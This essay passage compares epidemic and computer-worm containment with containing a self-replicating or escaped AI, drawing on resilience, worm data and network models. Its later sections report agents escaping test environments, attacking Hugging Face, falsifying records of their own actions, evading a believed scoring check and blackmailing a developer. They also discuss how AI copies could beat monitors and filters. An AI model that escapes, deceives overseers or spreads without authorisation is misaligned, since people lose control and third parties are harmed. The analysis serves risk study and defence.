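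Lenzer (2020) reported in *Covid-19*, a BMJ news article, that almost 6,300 medical practitioners and scientists had signed the Declaration within days. *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience* (2025), a review sympathetic to the Declaration, argues that its critics mistook herd immunity for a strategy, when it is a condition every strategy eventually reaches. That is a fair point, but strategies differ in how many people reach immunity by infection rather than vaccination.

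The reply came on 15 October as a letter in the Lancet, known as the John Snow Memorandum. Alwan, Burgess and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*, called the idea of letting the virus spread among low-risk people "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They argued that:

- uncontrolled spread among younger people would cause illness and death across the whole population and overwhelm health services
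- nobody knew how long immunity lasted, and if it faded, epidemics would recur
- vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of some populations, too many to isolate for long
- experience in many countries showed that outbreaks could not be confined to one part of society.

They wanted to suppress infections to a level that testing and tracing could handle until vaccines arrived, which they expected within months. Like the three professors, they considered special efforts to protect vulnerable people essential. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether to let p rise around those people.

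Suppose each infected person is infectious for 5 days. If 60% of the population catches the virus during the shielding period, the daily values of p in the formula add up to 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the shielded person in the example has a risk of about 26%. A faster epidemic would shorten the isolation but would not reduce this risk. If suppression keeps infections to 10% of the population until a vaccine arrives, the values add up to 0.5 and the risk is about 5%.

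Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than two months after the Declaration. If no vaccine had been coming, suppression would only have postponed most infections, and the case for focused protection would have been much stronger.

In *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19*, Smith, Yates and Ashby (2022) simulated shielding higher-risk people in an English city of a million, where 7% were at higher risk. Without shielding, 415 people per 100,000 died. With perfect shielding, 88 did, nearly all of them at lower risk, but intensive care units still needed more than ten times their capacity. When shielding was 20% less effective, deaths were more than 150% higher than with perfect shielding, because higher-risk people in the simulation were 50 times as likely to die if infected as lower-risk people. The basic scenarios probably exaggerate the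 speed of the epidemic, because nobody in them becomes more cautious as deaths rise.

Later experience also supports parts of the Declaration. Infection protected people well against severe disease for many months, though much less well against catching the Omicron variant. School closures set many pupils back. Sweden's excess deaths over the whole pandemic were low by European standards, but Swedes cut their contacts voluntarily and the government limited gatherings, so Sweden did not test focused protection. The evidence favours the Memorandum, however, on the narrower question of whether a country could keep a virus away from vulnerable people while it spread freely among everyone else.

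### What people would shield from AI

Some AI researchers now study how society could withstand dangerous AI systems, as well as how to prevent them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms, and treats it as an extra layer of defence in case technical safeguards fail. It calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes resilience as the capacity to repeatedly identify risks and possible responses, and to implement those responses while measuring whether they work. AI makes this harder because it changes quickly, may have very large effects and sometimes causes harm indirectly.

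These proposals cover many harms in which no AI system is out of control, such as misinformation and cyberattacks by people. If nobody can remove a runaway AI, the closest equivalents of the people on the shielding list would be the systems that society can't do without for long.

| System | What protection could mean | Everyday cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Shutdown and restart controls that people operate by hand and no network can reach | More staff on site, slower switching |
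| Water | Crews who can run pumps and treatment plants manually | Wages and training for skills they seldom use |
| Payments | Cash, and cards that work offline for several days | More fraud, and cash to store and move |
| Medical care | Stocks of medicine, generators, paper records | Expired stock, slower care |
| Command of weapons | Launch decisions and control signals that never pass through an AI | Slower response to a real attack |

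Governments have made a small start on the last row. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a way to verify it.

The Welsh experience suggests that such protection would be weakest where contact is unavoidable. Shielded patients avoided shops and relatives but still needed hospitals, and a power station that disconnects from the internet still needs software updates, spare parts and visiting engineers. In the formula, c would be the number of updates, messages and visits per day, p the share the AI had compromised, and b the chance that a compromised one got through. Checking the unavoidable contacts carefully would probably achieve more than banning many avoidable ones.

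Planners also have to choose between keeping a system's existing structure and changing it, which *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes as a tension between coping and transforming. Adding backup servers to a card payment system is coping, while redesigning it to work offline is transforming. The framework cites "AI-enhanced cyber defence" as one adaptation. It could find weaknesses faster than human staff, but if the defending AI shared a flaw with the attacking one, both might fail at the same time.

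### A threat that looks for the weak point

The leakage formula treats contacts as random. A virus reaches an unmasked carer only by chance, but an AI system might search for the equivalent weak point. Suppose a power company has 100 ways into its control system. An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time at 99 of them and 20% of the time at the last, an old connection that everyone has forgotten. An attacker that picks an entry at random succeeds about 0.3% of the time, but one that finds the old connection succeeds 20% of the time. Halving the risk at the other 99 entries would not lower that 20%.

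Gruetzemacher thinks security engineers can still protect the most important systems without outsmarting a superintelligent AI, if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For example, software cannot turn a valve that only moves by hand, so an attacker would have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading a person to turn it.

This approach requires a complete list of the conditions under which people could regain control, with a safeguard for each. Gruetzemacher suggests asking large groups of experts to compile it, but concedes that the work would have to continue indefinitely, that it is unclear which organisation could manage it, and that many of the measures might achieve little unless countries adopted them worldwide. As with the 100 entries, a single omission could be enough. Gaps involving people with legitimate access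 are the hardest to close, because someone has to be able to operate the protected systems.

### Tractable or distracting

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development and more certain than finding a way to give AI systems safe goals. Work on it can begin now, and much of it would also help in blackouts, wars and ordinary cyberattacks. Governments could start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings.

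Other writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expect that people could not manage a loss of control to a superintelligent system at all. They think such a system would find a route that no defender had imagined, so it must be stopped before anyone builds it. The two positions partly concern different systems. Hardened infrastructure could withstand a moderately capable AI and still fail against a far stronger one. Resilience therefore raises the level of ability at which an escape becomes unrecoverable, though nobody can estimate well by how much. It would be most useful against the weaker systems that are likely to cause trouble first.

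Protection could also reduce the effort that people put into prevention, as compensation for sick herds does among farmers. In the formula, if a shield halves c but confidence in it lets p triple, the daily risk rises to 1.5 times what it was. The Declaration openly proposed such an exchange, replacing restrictions on everyone with protection for some people. An AI company might similarly cite hardened power stations as a reason to release a riskier model.

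Gruetzemacher expects resilience to make officials more likely to shut down networks or electricity in time during an incident. They may otherwise refuse because of the harm to patients, food supplies and homes in winter, but a shutdown does less damage if hospitals have generators and cities have food stocks. Gruetzemacher adds that the threat of a shutdown might deter an AI system planning to take control, though only if the system believed that people would carry it out.

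Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on who pays for the protection. If AI companies had to pay for generators, food stocks and manual controls in proportion to the danger of their models, riskier models would cost them more. If taxpayers pay, the companies can take more risk at other people's expense.

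## Computer worms as a test between biology and AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from germs, insects and weeds, while a runaway AI would be software. Computer worms are also software, but they have cases, doubling times and containment windows, as diseases do. A worm copies itself from one computer to another without anybody's help, whereas a computer virus, in the strict sense, needs a user to open a file or a message. Researchers can sometimes time a worm's spread to the second because attempted infections show up in network traffic.

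### Five outbreaks

| Worm | Speed | Peak size | What ended its growth | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Across the United States overnight | Several thousand computers | Administrators disconnected and repaired machines | No known infections |
| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | 359,000 | A date set by its author | A second wave 12 days later, and thousands of unpatched machines after six weeks |
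| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | It ran out of vulnerable machines | Stray traffic for more than ten years |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions within about two months | 6.5 to 15 million, depending on the count | It ran out of vulnerable machines | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Around the world within a day | More than 200,000 | A researcher activated a hidden switch | Infections on unpatched machines for years |

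Robert Morris, a graduate student, released his worm at 18:00 on 2 November 1988. Moore, Shannon and Brown report in *Code-Red* that a warning that there might be "a virus loose on the Internet" followed about six and a half hours later. The worm had clogged the network by then, so the warning reached most administrators too late. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* recalled an estimate that Morris's worm had infected 10% of the internet.

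The first version of Code Red barely spread, because every copy tried to infect the same machines in the same order. On 19 July 2001 an altered version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It stopped at midnight because its author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. Defenders therefore knew the date of the next outbreak, but in the last week of July the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion predicted that 100,000 to 300,000 machines would be infected again within hours of the restart, and about 275,000 were infected by the end of 1 August. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the restart.

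Many of the machines became inactive each evening, which suggests that they were office computers whose owners did not know the vulnerable software was running on them. These owners resembled people who spread a disease without having symptoms.

Conficker appeared in November 2008. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses its author could have used to send it new instructions, but the worm kept spreading. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US government, reports that coalition members considered blocking the author their biggest success and failing to clean infected machines their biggest failure. Dark Reading (2012) puts the number of infected machines at about 6.5 million when the coalition cut off the author, while CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* gives an early peak of as many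 as 15 million.

Counts of infected computers are rough because the computers' internet addresses change. In August 2001 researchers saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes.

The WannaCry worm locked computers and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, starting on 12 May 2017. It affected at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, and the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, puts the number of cancelled appointments at more than 19,000. On the evening of 12 May, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins activated a switch in the worm that stopped it from locking more machines.

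### Slammer's containment window

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The worm carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures.

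In the epidemic models, the containment window is T × log₂(C/N₀). With a doubling time (T) of 8.5 seconds, responders who could clean 1,000 machines (C) and one machine infected at the start (N₀), the window lasts about 85 seconds. Doubling the responders' capacity adds 8.5 seconds. Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The filters reduced the load on networks but did not limit the spread.

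OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false before they must pause the activity. At Code Red's pace, 30 minutes is less than one doubling, and a capacity of 1,000 machines gives a window of about six hours, in which a person could make a decision. At Slammer's initial pace, 30 minutes is enough time for 212 doublings, far more than the worm needed to reach every machine it could infect.

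The useful decisions had to be made before the outbreak. Owners could have installed a six-month-old patch or authorised software to block suspicious traffic automatically. Automatic blocking can also stop legitimate traffic, because the software raises false alarms. Slammer was an easy case because few other programs needed the channel it used. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, filtering could have done more harm than the worm.

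Another option is to lengthen the doubling time. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues) proposes "throttling", a limit on how many new machines a computer may contact each second. Ordinary computers seldom contact more than one new web server a second, while Nimda, a 2001 worm, tried about 400. A limit of one would have slowed Nimda 400-fold, stretching a day's spread to more than a year. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues expected a slowdown of at most tenfold even if every computer had such a limit. For Slammer, a tenfold slowdown would stretch the 85-second window to 14 minutes, and a 400-fold slowdown to more than nine hours.

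### What automatic quarantine would need

*Internet Quarantine* (2003) examines how effective any automatic defence against worms would have to be. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable computers and varied the defence's reaction time, the kind of filter and the share of networks taking part. They ran each case at least 100 times and judged a defence by the infection level that 95% of the runs stayed below, because a defence designed for the average worm would often fail. They counted a defence as successful if no more than 1% of the machines were infected after 24 hours.

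One kind of filter, which blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, worked only if the defence reacted in less than 20 minutes. In the simulation, an infected computer took about 20 minutes to find its first victim, so blocking it sooner kept R below 1. With any longer delay, the worm would eventually have reached every vulnerable machine.

The other kind of filter recognises the worm itself and blocks its traffic from any source. It left defenders up to two hours to react, because a description taken from the first case stops every later copy. If each copy looks different, defenders need a new description for every infected machine, and in the extreme case the limit falls back to 20 minutes. An AI system that varied its approach to each target would push defenders toward the 20-minute limit.

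Faster worms leave less time under either method. If a worm made attempts at ten times Code Red's rate, defenders had to react within 3 minutes to hold infections to 10% by blocking computers, or within 18 minutes by recognising the worm. At a hundred times Code Red's rate, they had to react within about 2 minutes even when recognising the worm.

These figures are for simulations in which every network takes part. When three-quarters of customer networks, chosen at random, filtered their own traffic within two hours, the simulated Code Red still reached more than a quarter of the machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers alone kept infections below 5% of the machines, because those providers also carry other networks' traffic. The 100 largest providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the remaining gap let a worm ten times faster than Code Red infect at least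 18% of the machines, however quickly the defence reacted.

A few large companies could thus do more than thousands of small ones. If copies of a rogue AI needed rented data-centre hardware, the cloud companies would be in a similar position. Copies on household devices would be harder to cut off in this way.

### Networks with hubs

The worm that Moore and colleagues studied chose its targets at random, but many infections travel along existing links, such as people's email contacts. Some computers or people are hubs, with far more links than others. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argue that hubs can remove the threshold below which an infection dies out.

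In their model, an infected computer passes the infection along each of its links at one rate and recovers at another, after which it can be infected again. The infection rate divided by the recovery rate is λ (lambda), the effective spreading rate. If every computer has k links, the infection persists only when λ is above about 1/k, which is about 0.17 for six links.

A standard approximation for uneven networks puts the threshold at the average of k divided by the average of k². Suppose 99 of every 100 computers have 5 links and the hundredth has 105. The average is still six, but the average of k² is 135 instead of 36, and the threshold falls to 0.04. Hubs catch the infection easily because they have many links, and then pass it to many others. In a scale-free network, where the share of computers with k links falls as a power of k, the average of k² can grow without limit as the network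 grows. The threshold then shrinks towards zero, and an infection can persist at any spreading rate.

The result might explain how computer viruses persist for so long while infecting so few computers. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although anti-virus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Most infected only a tiny share of computers. Without hubs, this combination of long survival and low infection would require nearly every virus to have a spreading rate just above the threshold, which is implausible.

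Even without an epidemic threshold, a worm that spreads slowly enough would infect very few computers. For a network with an average of six links, the model puts the infected share at about 2e^(−1/(3λ)). That is 7% of computers when λ is 0.1 and 0.25% when λ is 0.05, but only about one in nine million when λ is 0.02. At that last level, the infection would soon die out in any network of realistic size. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) confirms that finite networks do have a threshold, though models without hubs can overestimate it tenfold or more. The threshold also depends on features other than hubs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2008), in *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks*, describe scale-free networks that keep a threshold because of how their parts connect.

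The most damaging objection, from Balthrop and colleagues, is that Slammer spread over a network in which almost any computer could reach any other, so there were no hubs to protect. Protecting hubs would have been difficult even in email networks, where stopping an epidemic would have required protecting the best-connected 10% of users in one university's address books and about 87% in one corporate department's email traffic. A worm's author can also change how it finds targets, which changes the network it spreads over.

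The message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 was a hub in this sense, because one agent's plan could reach all the others through it. As the theory predicts, erasing the board interrupted the spread until the agents built a new one. Balthrop and colleagues had warned about this kind of change in the network.

### Patches, switches and machines that nobody fixes

A vaccine has to reach every person as a separate dose. A patch is a file that a company can send to all its customers at almost no cost, and it protects every machine that installs it. Four of the five worms exploited flaws that already had a patch, which people had not installed. The patches came out 16 days before Code Red first appeared, six months before Slammer, four weeks before Conficker and about two months before WannaCry.

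The reasons were mostly ordinary. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009, more than two months after its release. Before WannaCry, the health service's technology body assessed cyber security at 88 trusts, and none passed. The body had no power to make them improve, according to The Herald.

Unpatched machines then become a reservoir, as wild animals do for some diseases. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, followed Conficker in 62 countries for almost six years. In the median country the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. At that rate a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one. Several countries had national centres that told internet providers which customers were infected and helped those customers clean their machines, but infections fell no faster there.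 Providers may have seen little point in pursuing a worm whose author had lost control of it. About 15% of the addresses infected by a newer criminal program also appeared in the Conficker records, so the neglected machines were probably open to other attackers.

A hidden switch has no real counterpart in epidemiology. Hutchins could stop copies of WannaCry without knowing where they were, because they all checked the same signal. But that was luck, since Slammer had no switch, and Code Red's timer restarted the worm after stopping it. A switch also leaves the software flaw in place, so somebody can release a new version without the switch.

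AI developers could deliberately build something similar into their models. In the essay *AI Replication* (2024), the security engineer Chris Rohlf suggests weaknesses or identifying marks that would let other machines recognise a model and limit what it can do. He concedes that bad actors could remove such features or never include them.

### Would AI meet the limits that worms met?

Rohlf's essay mainly argues that autonomous replication by AI was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. A replicating model needs computing power, storage and money, and large models need specialised chips that most computers lack. The model could try to take over other people's machines, as worms did, but large worm outbreaks became rarer after about 2010 because software became harder to attack, patches spread faster, defenders learned to work together and computers became less alike. Spies and criminals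 also considered flaws unknown to defenders too valuable to use in an easily noticed worm. An AI agent usually cannot study a distant system closely enough to find a reliable way in. Rohlf was more worried that an agent might break out of its own test environment, which it can examine directly.

Rohlf's essay states that no 2024 model had the skills to break into systems in this way, but that claim no longer holds for newer models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of their tests and then broke into Hugging Face's real systems, so Rohlf was right about which danger would come first. Palisade's replication tests and Anthropic's experiment with GLM-5.2 are also evidence against the claim about ability, though Anthropic's target machines had no password.

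The argument that lack of money would stop an AI from copying itself was never very strong, even on Rohlf's own figures. Rohlf thinks that a single reward for reporting a software flaw could pay for several months of computing, and that ordinary online work would probably earn enough to keep an agent running. Training new models would cost far more, so lack of money is a better barrier to self-improvement than to copying.

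The argument about hardware holds up better. A copy of Slammer took up 404 bytes, so a computer with a connection of 100 megabits a second could in theory send more than 30,000 copies every second. A small model with 20 gigabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to cross the same connection. If each copy did nothing but send out one new copy at a time, the population would double every 27 minutes, which is closer to Code Red's pace than to Slammer's. Connections inside a data centre can be a hundred times faster, and copies that downloaded published weights could spread to several machines at once. But a model also has to find a suitable machine and start running there, and the Anthropic researchers expected a doubling time of days. At that rate, people would have time to decide what to do if they noticed the spread.

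If attackers gave up worms because quiet methods pay better, an AI system that wanted to keep its machines would also have reason to stay quiet. Rohlf's point therefore suggests that a sudden, visible outbreak is less likely, but it does not rule out slow replication that nobody sees. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues wrote that if the worm had stopped after ten minutes and lain dormant, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and investigators might never have found many of the infected machines.

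Rohlf also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because the same skills that find flaws can also fix them. That may be right about finding flaws and writing patches. But in four of the five outbreaks the patch already existed, so AI would have changed the result only if owners had let it install the patch.

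## Where a spreading AI differs from a pathogen or a pest

The fifth premise of the containment-window argument is that an out-of-control AI system would share the features named in the other four. It would grow by reproducing, it would cost more to stop the longer it ran, people would notice it late, and some of them would keep quiet while institutions acted slowly. Computer worms show that software can spread this way. But a worm repeats the same few steps on every machine, uses few of the machine's resources, and has no users who would miss it. An advanced AI system might differ in all three respects.

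### An opponent that plans

A virus adapts to a vaccine only after people start using it, as copies that happen to carry a mutation that gets past the vaccine leave more descendants. A system that can plan could prepare for a countermeasure before anyone used it. Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial incidents because an accident stops when people break the connections that drive it, whereas an adversary works against each new measure. A planning system might also deliberately change the doubling time in the window formula. It could copy itself slowly at first and quickly once responders were busy elsewhere, so early case counts would be a poor guide to later ones.

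Current agents already conceal things, though on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all minor. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the software that scored their test, not people. But a falsified record also misleads people who read it, including those deciding whether there is an emergency.

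An AI system could also persuade people to help it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research) gives the rabies virus as an example of a pathogen that manipulates its hosts. The virus does much the same thing to every animal, though, while a language model can tailor its argument to the person. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which it could use to gain other abilities, including replication. They cite a magazine report of an AI agent that blackmailed a developer.

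They were answering the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks it premature to call such behaviour deception. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that models trained on human writing produce deceptive text when the situation resembles a story in which deception makes sense. If he is right, models have no lasting aim of escaping, and serious incidents should be rarer. Whether he is right makes little difference once an incident has begun, because a person persuaded by a model to restart a server will restart it whether or not the model has such an aim.

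### Copies that share what they learn

Someone who has just caught smallpox cannot pass it on for days, which gives contact tracers time to reach them before they infect others. A copy of a model can start work as soon as it is running. The only comparable delay is the time it takes to find a machine and move the weights there. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, which would take 22 hours to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, compared with 27 minutes for a small model. Responders could use those hours only if someone was monitoring the connection.

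Copies can also learn from one another's failures. Suppose one in 100 approaches to some obstacle works. If 1,000 copies each try one approach at random, about 10 get through. If they share notes, never repeat a failure and reuse whatever works, they find the right approach on about the 50th attempt, and roughly 950 get through.

The agents in the July attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could use the result. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Worker ants sacrifice themselves in a comparable way, and social insects are harder to eradicate than other species.

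But shared notes also spread mistakes. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers, and newcomers picked up this belief from the agents already there. Much of their effort, including the attack itself, went into evading this nonexistent check. Defenders could in principle plant false information to misdirect effort in the same way, though a system that expected decoys would be harder to mislead.

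Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. That rate is near the top of the range in Tencent's tests of how readily agents adopt an unsafe plan. Ordinary agents would probably join less often, since the agents on the board had already chosen to use an unauthorised site. Uniformity is also a weakness for the attacker. Just as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety, a flaw that let defenders stop one copy of a rogue model would probably let them stop the rest.

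### Hardware as habitat

An AI system can exist only where there are computers that can run it, just as the emerald ash borer lives only where there are ash trees. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Some of these might be enough for it to survive locally.

For the largest models this habitat is small, so there are far fewer places to look for one than for a virus. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found only 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of those offer GPUs, the chips that large models run on. China and the United States had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, and that a handful of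 factories make nearly all the best ones.

The list is much longer for an already trained model. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. Governments trying to contain a dangerous model would therefore have to monitor even small clusters, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that never training such a model would be far easier.

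The habitat is also growing. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers often tune small models to do well on tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The computing needed to train a given ability is also falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. An ability that takes 10,000 GPUs to train today would take about 1,100 after two years at the low rate and 3 at the high rate.

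In 2024, METR already did not think hardware would stop rogue agents. In the passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, it reasoned that they could obtain GPUs in many ways, and that a 5% share of one kind of email fraud would bring them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. However, buying or renting hardware leaves records, and an agent that needs more hardware leaves more of them. So for now, the need for hardware does limit where the most capable systems can spread, and those are the systems people worry about most. But that limit is a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

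### What the defenders hold

An AI company starts with advantages that epidemiologists have to work for. It has the model's exact weights, the equivalent of a pathogen's genome, and it can usually withdraw access and keeps logs. OpenAI gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which they used to work out when individual agents had found the message board and when they had joined the attack. Disease outbreaks leave no comparable record. However, the logs cover only copies on the company's own systems, and good records did not stop OpenAI's staff from misreading the agents' activity when they saw it in May and June.

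Developers can also run an exact copy of the model as often as they like and observe what it does. Müller and colleagues object that such tests measure only behaviour and so can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test runs will not reveal it. A million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100 dangerous failures.

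Defenders can use AI themselves. Boudry expects well-behaved systems to hunt down runaway ones, in an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won for good after decades. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is a good argument against the view that one escape would end humanity. It does not help much with containment, because he also thinks that freely reproducing AI systems would probably be very hard to stamp out. He and his critics more or less agree that there is a containment window and that it closes.

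The greatest advantage, which Rohin Shah raised against Krakovna, is that people can decline to build or run a dangerous system. Biology offers one similar choice, over mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that such bacteria could plausibly evade predators, bacteria-killing viruses and much of the human immune system, and that researchers might be able to make them within a few decades. Laboratory containment does not reassure them, because most of the roughly 70 recorded human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016 were accidents, and a single escape might be irreversible. They conclude that direct experimentation is best avoided.

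Barnett reasons in nearly the same way about dangerous models and describes a regime for acting on that reasoning: a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing, AI chips gathered in monitored data centres, and inspections by other states. Abstaining would be harder with AI, because plenty of people would pay for a more capable system, whereas few have anything to gain from owning mirror bacteria.

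### Spread on purpose

In the 1930s Australian sugar growers imported the cane toad to eat the beetles in their crop. The toads mostly ignored the beetles, spread across the continent and poisoned the native animals that tried to eat them. DiscoPosse's *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) uses this as a warning about AI. People introduced the toads deliberately, as they do AI, but the toads were useless to the growers, who had no reason to defend them.

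Invasive plants sold by nurseries are a closer match for a spreading AI than a virus is, because some people benefit from them. Water hyacinth forms mats that block light to the water below, and lantana is invasive in more than 60 countries, according to doc.surf's *Invasive species*. Gardeners helped spread both for their flowers. Buyers enjoy the plants and nurseries profit from them, while people downstream pay to clear the river. An infected person rarely gains from a virus and wants to be rid of it, but a firm that uses an AI system for its accounts would lose by removing it. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the option of restraint.

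Deliberate spread can make a threat permanent even when R is below 1. Suppose each copy leads to only 0.5 new ones. A single release then produces 2 copies on average, counting the original, and dies out. But if people keep releasing 100 copies a week because they find the system useful, about 200 new copies appear each week, and the system can't be eradicated until the releases stop.

On the other hand, a product has sellers, customer lists and owners who can be reached. A ban on selling an invasive plant works at the nursery, before anyone has to search a riverbank for it, and a supplier can patch or replace a model that its customers still want. Boudry argues more broadly that companies, customers and regulators all prefer obedient, helpful AI, so people are breeding it for tameness, as they did with dogs. In biology, the mark of domestication is control over reproduction. By that standard,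 house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, as Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* observes. Cats may be a better comparison than dogs, since people love and feed them, but Australian conservationists have to build fences to keep them away from bilbies.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that domestication is not a reassuring precedent, because breeders selected for traits such as coat colour that had no bearing on control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which makes them harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence, since a chess program can only choose moves.

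They also disagree about how close the danger is. The three had warned of a coming "Wuhan moment" for AI that can evolve. Boudry replied that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been competing in the wild for millions of years, while AI has never reproduced without people. The three say they meant only that everyone knew the routes by which such a virus could emerge and that stricter rules could have narrowed them. Neither side has a measurement that settles this. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment can evolve enough to warrant controls.

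### Bacteria and insurgents

AI agents might be able to restrain other agents that go wrong. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests this idea in a simulated economy of 100 farms, each run by an AI agent. The farms must trade with one another to make beer, and each then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to spend on expanding. Farms that expand take over farms that close, so generosity tends to die out. When the farms started with a rule to give people at least half, people received 14% of the beer over 100 rounds. The share was 22% when the farms also refused to trade with stingy partners, and 27% when they shunned partners who did not police others. The best rule, at 33%, relaxed the restrictions when generosity became rare. Sharing declined over time in every version.

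Refusing to trade is a form of quarantine by neighbours, and it has its own containment window. In a simplified version of the model, selfish farms can trade only with each other, so their growth is proportional to their share of the population, u. Generous farms also trade only with each other and give away a fraction s of what they make, so their growth is proportional to (1 − s)(1 − u). The selfish farms grow faster once u exceeds (1 − s)/(2 − s). If generous farms give away half, this threshold is one-third of the population.

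The model has agents copying themselves, which did not happen in the attack on Hugging Face. What spread there was ideas, and Chassang compares this to the way bacteria pass plasmids, small rings of DNA, to unrelated neighbours. Plasmids are important in the spread of antibiotic resistance, and medicine's experience with resistance suggests three rules to him:

- Never expose agents to weak safeguards without containing them. Antibiotic doses too low to kill bacteria favour resistant ones, and agents that keep meeting weak defences can learn to get round them and pass on the knowledge in files. Responders should therefore also find and lock away whatever a rogue agent has written.
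- Regulate stress tests according to the abilities they might produce, as biosafety committees do for work on pathogens.
- Hold something in reserve. The World Health Organization restricts certain antibiotics to cases where others fail, and developers could likewise keep their strongest models for monitoring, so that other agents cannot adapt to them.

Other work supports the worry about partial controls. The HUN-REN researchers hold that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for the traits that escape it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models four types of AI: those that follow their own aims, those that comply, those that only appear to comply, and those that replicate outside human control. Penalties can favour either of the last two. Suppose 970 systems openly follow their own aims, there are 10 of each other type, and inspectors remove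 95% of the openly disobedient systems in each round. After two rounds about 32 systems remain, and 20 of them belong to the last two types. Retraining the whole model would avoid this, but only for copies the developer can reach.

There is little direct evidence that weak defences have trained AI agents. A new message board appeared within days of OpenAI's July repair. This resembles acquired resistance, but it may only show that similar models find the same gap twice, because agents launched on 8 July seem to have discovered one another anew.

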